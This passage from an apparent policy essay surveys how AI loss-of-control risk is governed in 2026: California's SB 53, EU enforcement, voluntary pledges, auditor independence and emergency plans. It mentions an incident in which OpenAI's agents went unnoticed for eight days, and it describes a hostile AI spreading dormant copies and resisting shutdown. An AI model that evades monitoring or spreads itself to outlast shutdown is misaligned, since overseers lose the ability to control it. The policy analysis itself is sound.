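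The state could also learn of such cases from employees. SB 53 protects staff who warn managers or the authorities of a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have qualified, and a post on X is not a protected disclosure. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff who report a violation, but a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law.

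### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Vague wording can therefore still help a company after its promises become legally binding.

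The larger cases concern Hugging Face. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November the state sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

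Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal idea that states have also used against opioid makers. A court that finds a public nuisance can order a company to change its conduct and pay to fix the problem, which could cost far more than $1 million. General law may therefore be a bigger threat to developers than the law written for them, although the courts have yet to decide whether public nuisance applies in this case.

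Other states acted sooner. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, all Republicans, told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to preserve its records and to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that its testing was safe. Stopping the tests would prevent a repeat of the incident, but a developer that never tests a model for hacking won't know how dangerous the model is. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

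### The European code

The EU code of practice is more demanding on paper. Stix and colleagues note that it lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that limit. They must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and let outsiders evaluate the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so OpenAI may well have had to report the Hugging Face case in Europe.

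OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the AI Act, but must find another way to show that they meet them.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, two thousand times the Californian maximum. The Commission can also demand access to a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. These powers are only four months old, and the Commission took two years to fine the social network X under a different law, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will enforce this one.

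The code has two weaknesses as a protection against loss of control. Companies choose their own limits for acceptable risk, as they do in California. The AI Act also mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so most of it may not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested keeping their most worrying models for internal research.

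### Voluntary pledges

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the December 3 Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

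Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety teams, so companies such as SpaceX will have to do more to keep the first promise. The auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the standards, so at first they will have little besides a company's own rules to judge it by.

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on risks that include control of models and told Emil Michael to set up an incident reporting system, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon before the government blacklisted the company. Developers may hesitate to report a failure to an official who could use it against them in a contract dispute.

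The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

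| Measure | Main duty relevant to loss of control | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers models evading control | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code and AI Act | Assess and mitigate loss of control, and stay within a limit set in advance | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or withdrawal from the market |
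| White House accord | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor | Auditors the companies hire | None specified |
| Paris Call | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts | Nobody named | None specified |

Voluntary measures may still have some effect. American regulators can treat a broken public promise as deception, and an auditor who finds something alarming can resign publicly. But these measures give a company little reason to delay a valuable model when a rival won't delay its own.

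### The people who check

Few public bodies have the expertise to check a frontier developer's work. The largest, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in 2025 that it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Anthropic's safety research may use roughly $400 million of compute in a single quarter, about five times the institute's annual budget. In 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At $250,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for compute. Both budgets may have changed since these figures were reported.

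The British institute probably has enough people to assess AI companies regularly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it twice a year at nine companies would need about 11 people. Access is the harder problem, because the British and American institutes both began without any legal power to demand it. METR saw a lot at Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what METR could examine and publish. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it doesn't have to give them any particular access.

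Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and proposes that the law require every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. Someone would still have to decide who counts as qualified and who pays.

Audits can be much less reliable when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported that pollution was within the legal limit when it was not. In an experiment with several hundred of these factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to give a factory a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the White House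 accord, companies hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories normally did. AI evaluators have reputations to protect and may be more honest, but nobody has tested this.

Independence is also difficult because so few people understand frontier models. Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to the British institute. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and has now joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, has 13 authors. One has since gone to Anthropic, two to the donor Coefficient Giving, and one to the California office that receives incident reports. An adviser to the report has gone to OpenAI.

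An evaluator who may soon want a job at the company being tested has a reason to soften findings, though this doesn't show that anyone has done so. But a government that refused to hire people from the industry would have trouble finding staff who could spot a misleading test. Waiting periods between jobs would help reduce the conflict of interest, as would paying evaluators from a fund that companies finance but don't control.

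### If control were lost

Preparation for an actual loss of control is at a much earlier stage. Gruetzemacher notes that most of the directly relevant work appeared in the past year or so. In 2025 the research organisation RAND published two early outlines. Somani and colleagues emphasise coordination among the organisations that would have to respond, and Boudreaux and colleagues describe the institutions that governments would need first.

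Gruetzemacher's own plan depends on whether a system is working against the people trying to stop it. If it isn't, automatic circuit breakers are enough. This would be the case if many trading agents competed so fast that they drained a market before anyone could intervene. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have circuit breakers, which can cut off a process immediately without a political decision and let people restart it soon afterwards.

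People would need a plan for escalating their response to a hostile AI system. They would first isolate the system and watch it closely, then shut down networks and data centres, and in the worst case cut off power and shut down factories despite enormous harm to the population. They would also have to find every dormant copy before restoring service, or the system could start again as soon as the power came back.

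Another 2025 RAND paper, by Michael Vermeer, examines the bluntest options for stopping an AI that has spread around the world: using specialised AI to hunt it, shutting down the global internet, or setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. There would be so few good options that researchers have to consider even the last of these.

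Better preparation can make leaders more willing to act. If an internet shutdown would kill 1,000 people but save 100,000 in a real emergency, it is worth ordering when the chance of a real emergency is above 1%. If hospitals and food suppliers had backups that cut the deaths from a shutdown to 100, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Stockpiles and backup systems would also help in ordinary disasters, which makes them easier to justify to people who doubt the risk.

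It is unclear who would give the orders to shut down a runaway AI. A developer could switch off its own data centre, but not copies running on other companies' computers. A 1934 law gives the American president emergency powers over communications, but Congress wrote it for wartime and nobody has tested it on a runaway AI. Shutting down copies abroad would require other governments' consent, or someone to act without it.

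Gruetzemacher's plan doesn't cover how to detect or confirm a loss of control, but detection failed in July, when OpenAI took eight days to notice what its agents were doing. Emergency plans can't help much if nobody knows there is an emergency. In its policy paper, Anthropic lists concrete defences against engineered viruses, from screening orders for synthetic DNA to stockpiling protective equipment, but admits that the corresponding work on loss of control is "less developed". This part of the problem looks neglected even compared with the rest of the field.

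### Money in politics

Whether governments require more depends partly on who funds election campaigns. In August 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future began raising money to oppose AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

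By October 2026 it was struggling. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. It had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Groups that favour safety rules were gaining on Leading the Future, which opposes regulation. Public First, which Anthropic backs, had just given $3 million to support the congressional campaign of SB 53's author, Scott Wiener. Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supports. These sums total about $8 million. Leading the Future had already spent $28.4 million and still had over $20 million in cash.

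AI money is on both sides of the political fight over regulation, which complicates the idea that the industry simply buys its way out of rules. But voters may agree with Anthropic about safety and still not want a company to help choose the legislators who will regulate it.

### What more rules might cost

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws. Detailed tests written into law in 2023 would have been designed for chatbots, and companies might still be spending time on them while the real danger came from groups of agents. Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing an earlier, broader bill by Wiener in 2024, warning that it might give people a "false sense of security".

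Rules that delay better AI also have drawbacks. If that AI is worth 1% of GDP a year to Americans, a one-month delay costs them about $26 billion. People may also die if the delayed model would have helped to find a treatment. Officials could also use a power to block models to punish their critics. A California court has already found that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for criticising the government.

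At Jones's value for a life, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of every American dying by about 1 in 130,000. Even someone who thinks the risk is small could accept that delay, provided the rule reduces the risk. The critics' best argument is that it might not, because a bad rule could occupy safety researchers with paperwork or hold back a careful company while a careless one catches up.

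That argument is much stronger against detailed technical rules than against reporting and auditing, which cause very little delay. A duty to report break-ins would take a developer a few days of staff time. The summer's incidents are also a reason not to rely on the present transparency laws, because California's law, SB 53, did not require a report of the most serious case. Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was a strong law, but by September, Pho reports, he thought the state should have adopted the original draft. Anthropic now argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous releases, with safeguards against misuse of that power.

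On December 7, California legislators introduced several stricter bills. One would place independent safety auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Another, SB 27, would set minimum spending on safety and security, limit the share of compute that goes to AI research, and delay the use of new models in that research. Of these measures, SB 27 comes closest to requiring the attention that competition discourages. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports SB 27, but he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that risk is worth taking because AI may fully automate its own development in less than a year.

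Congress could override state AI laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state rules on developing AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. Anthropic says Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes.
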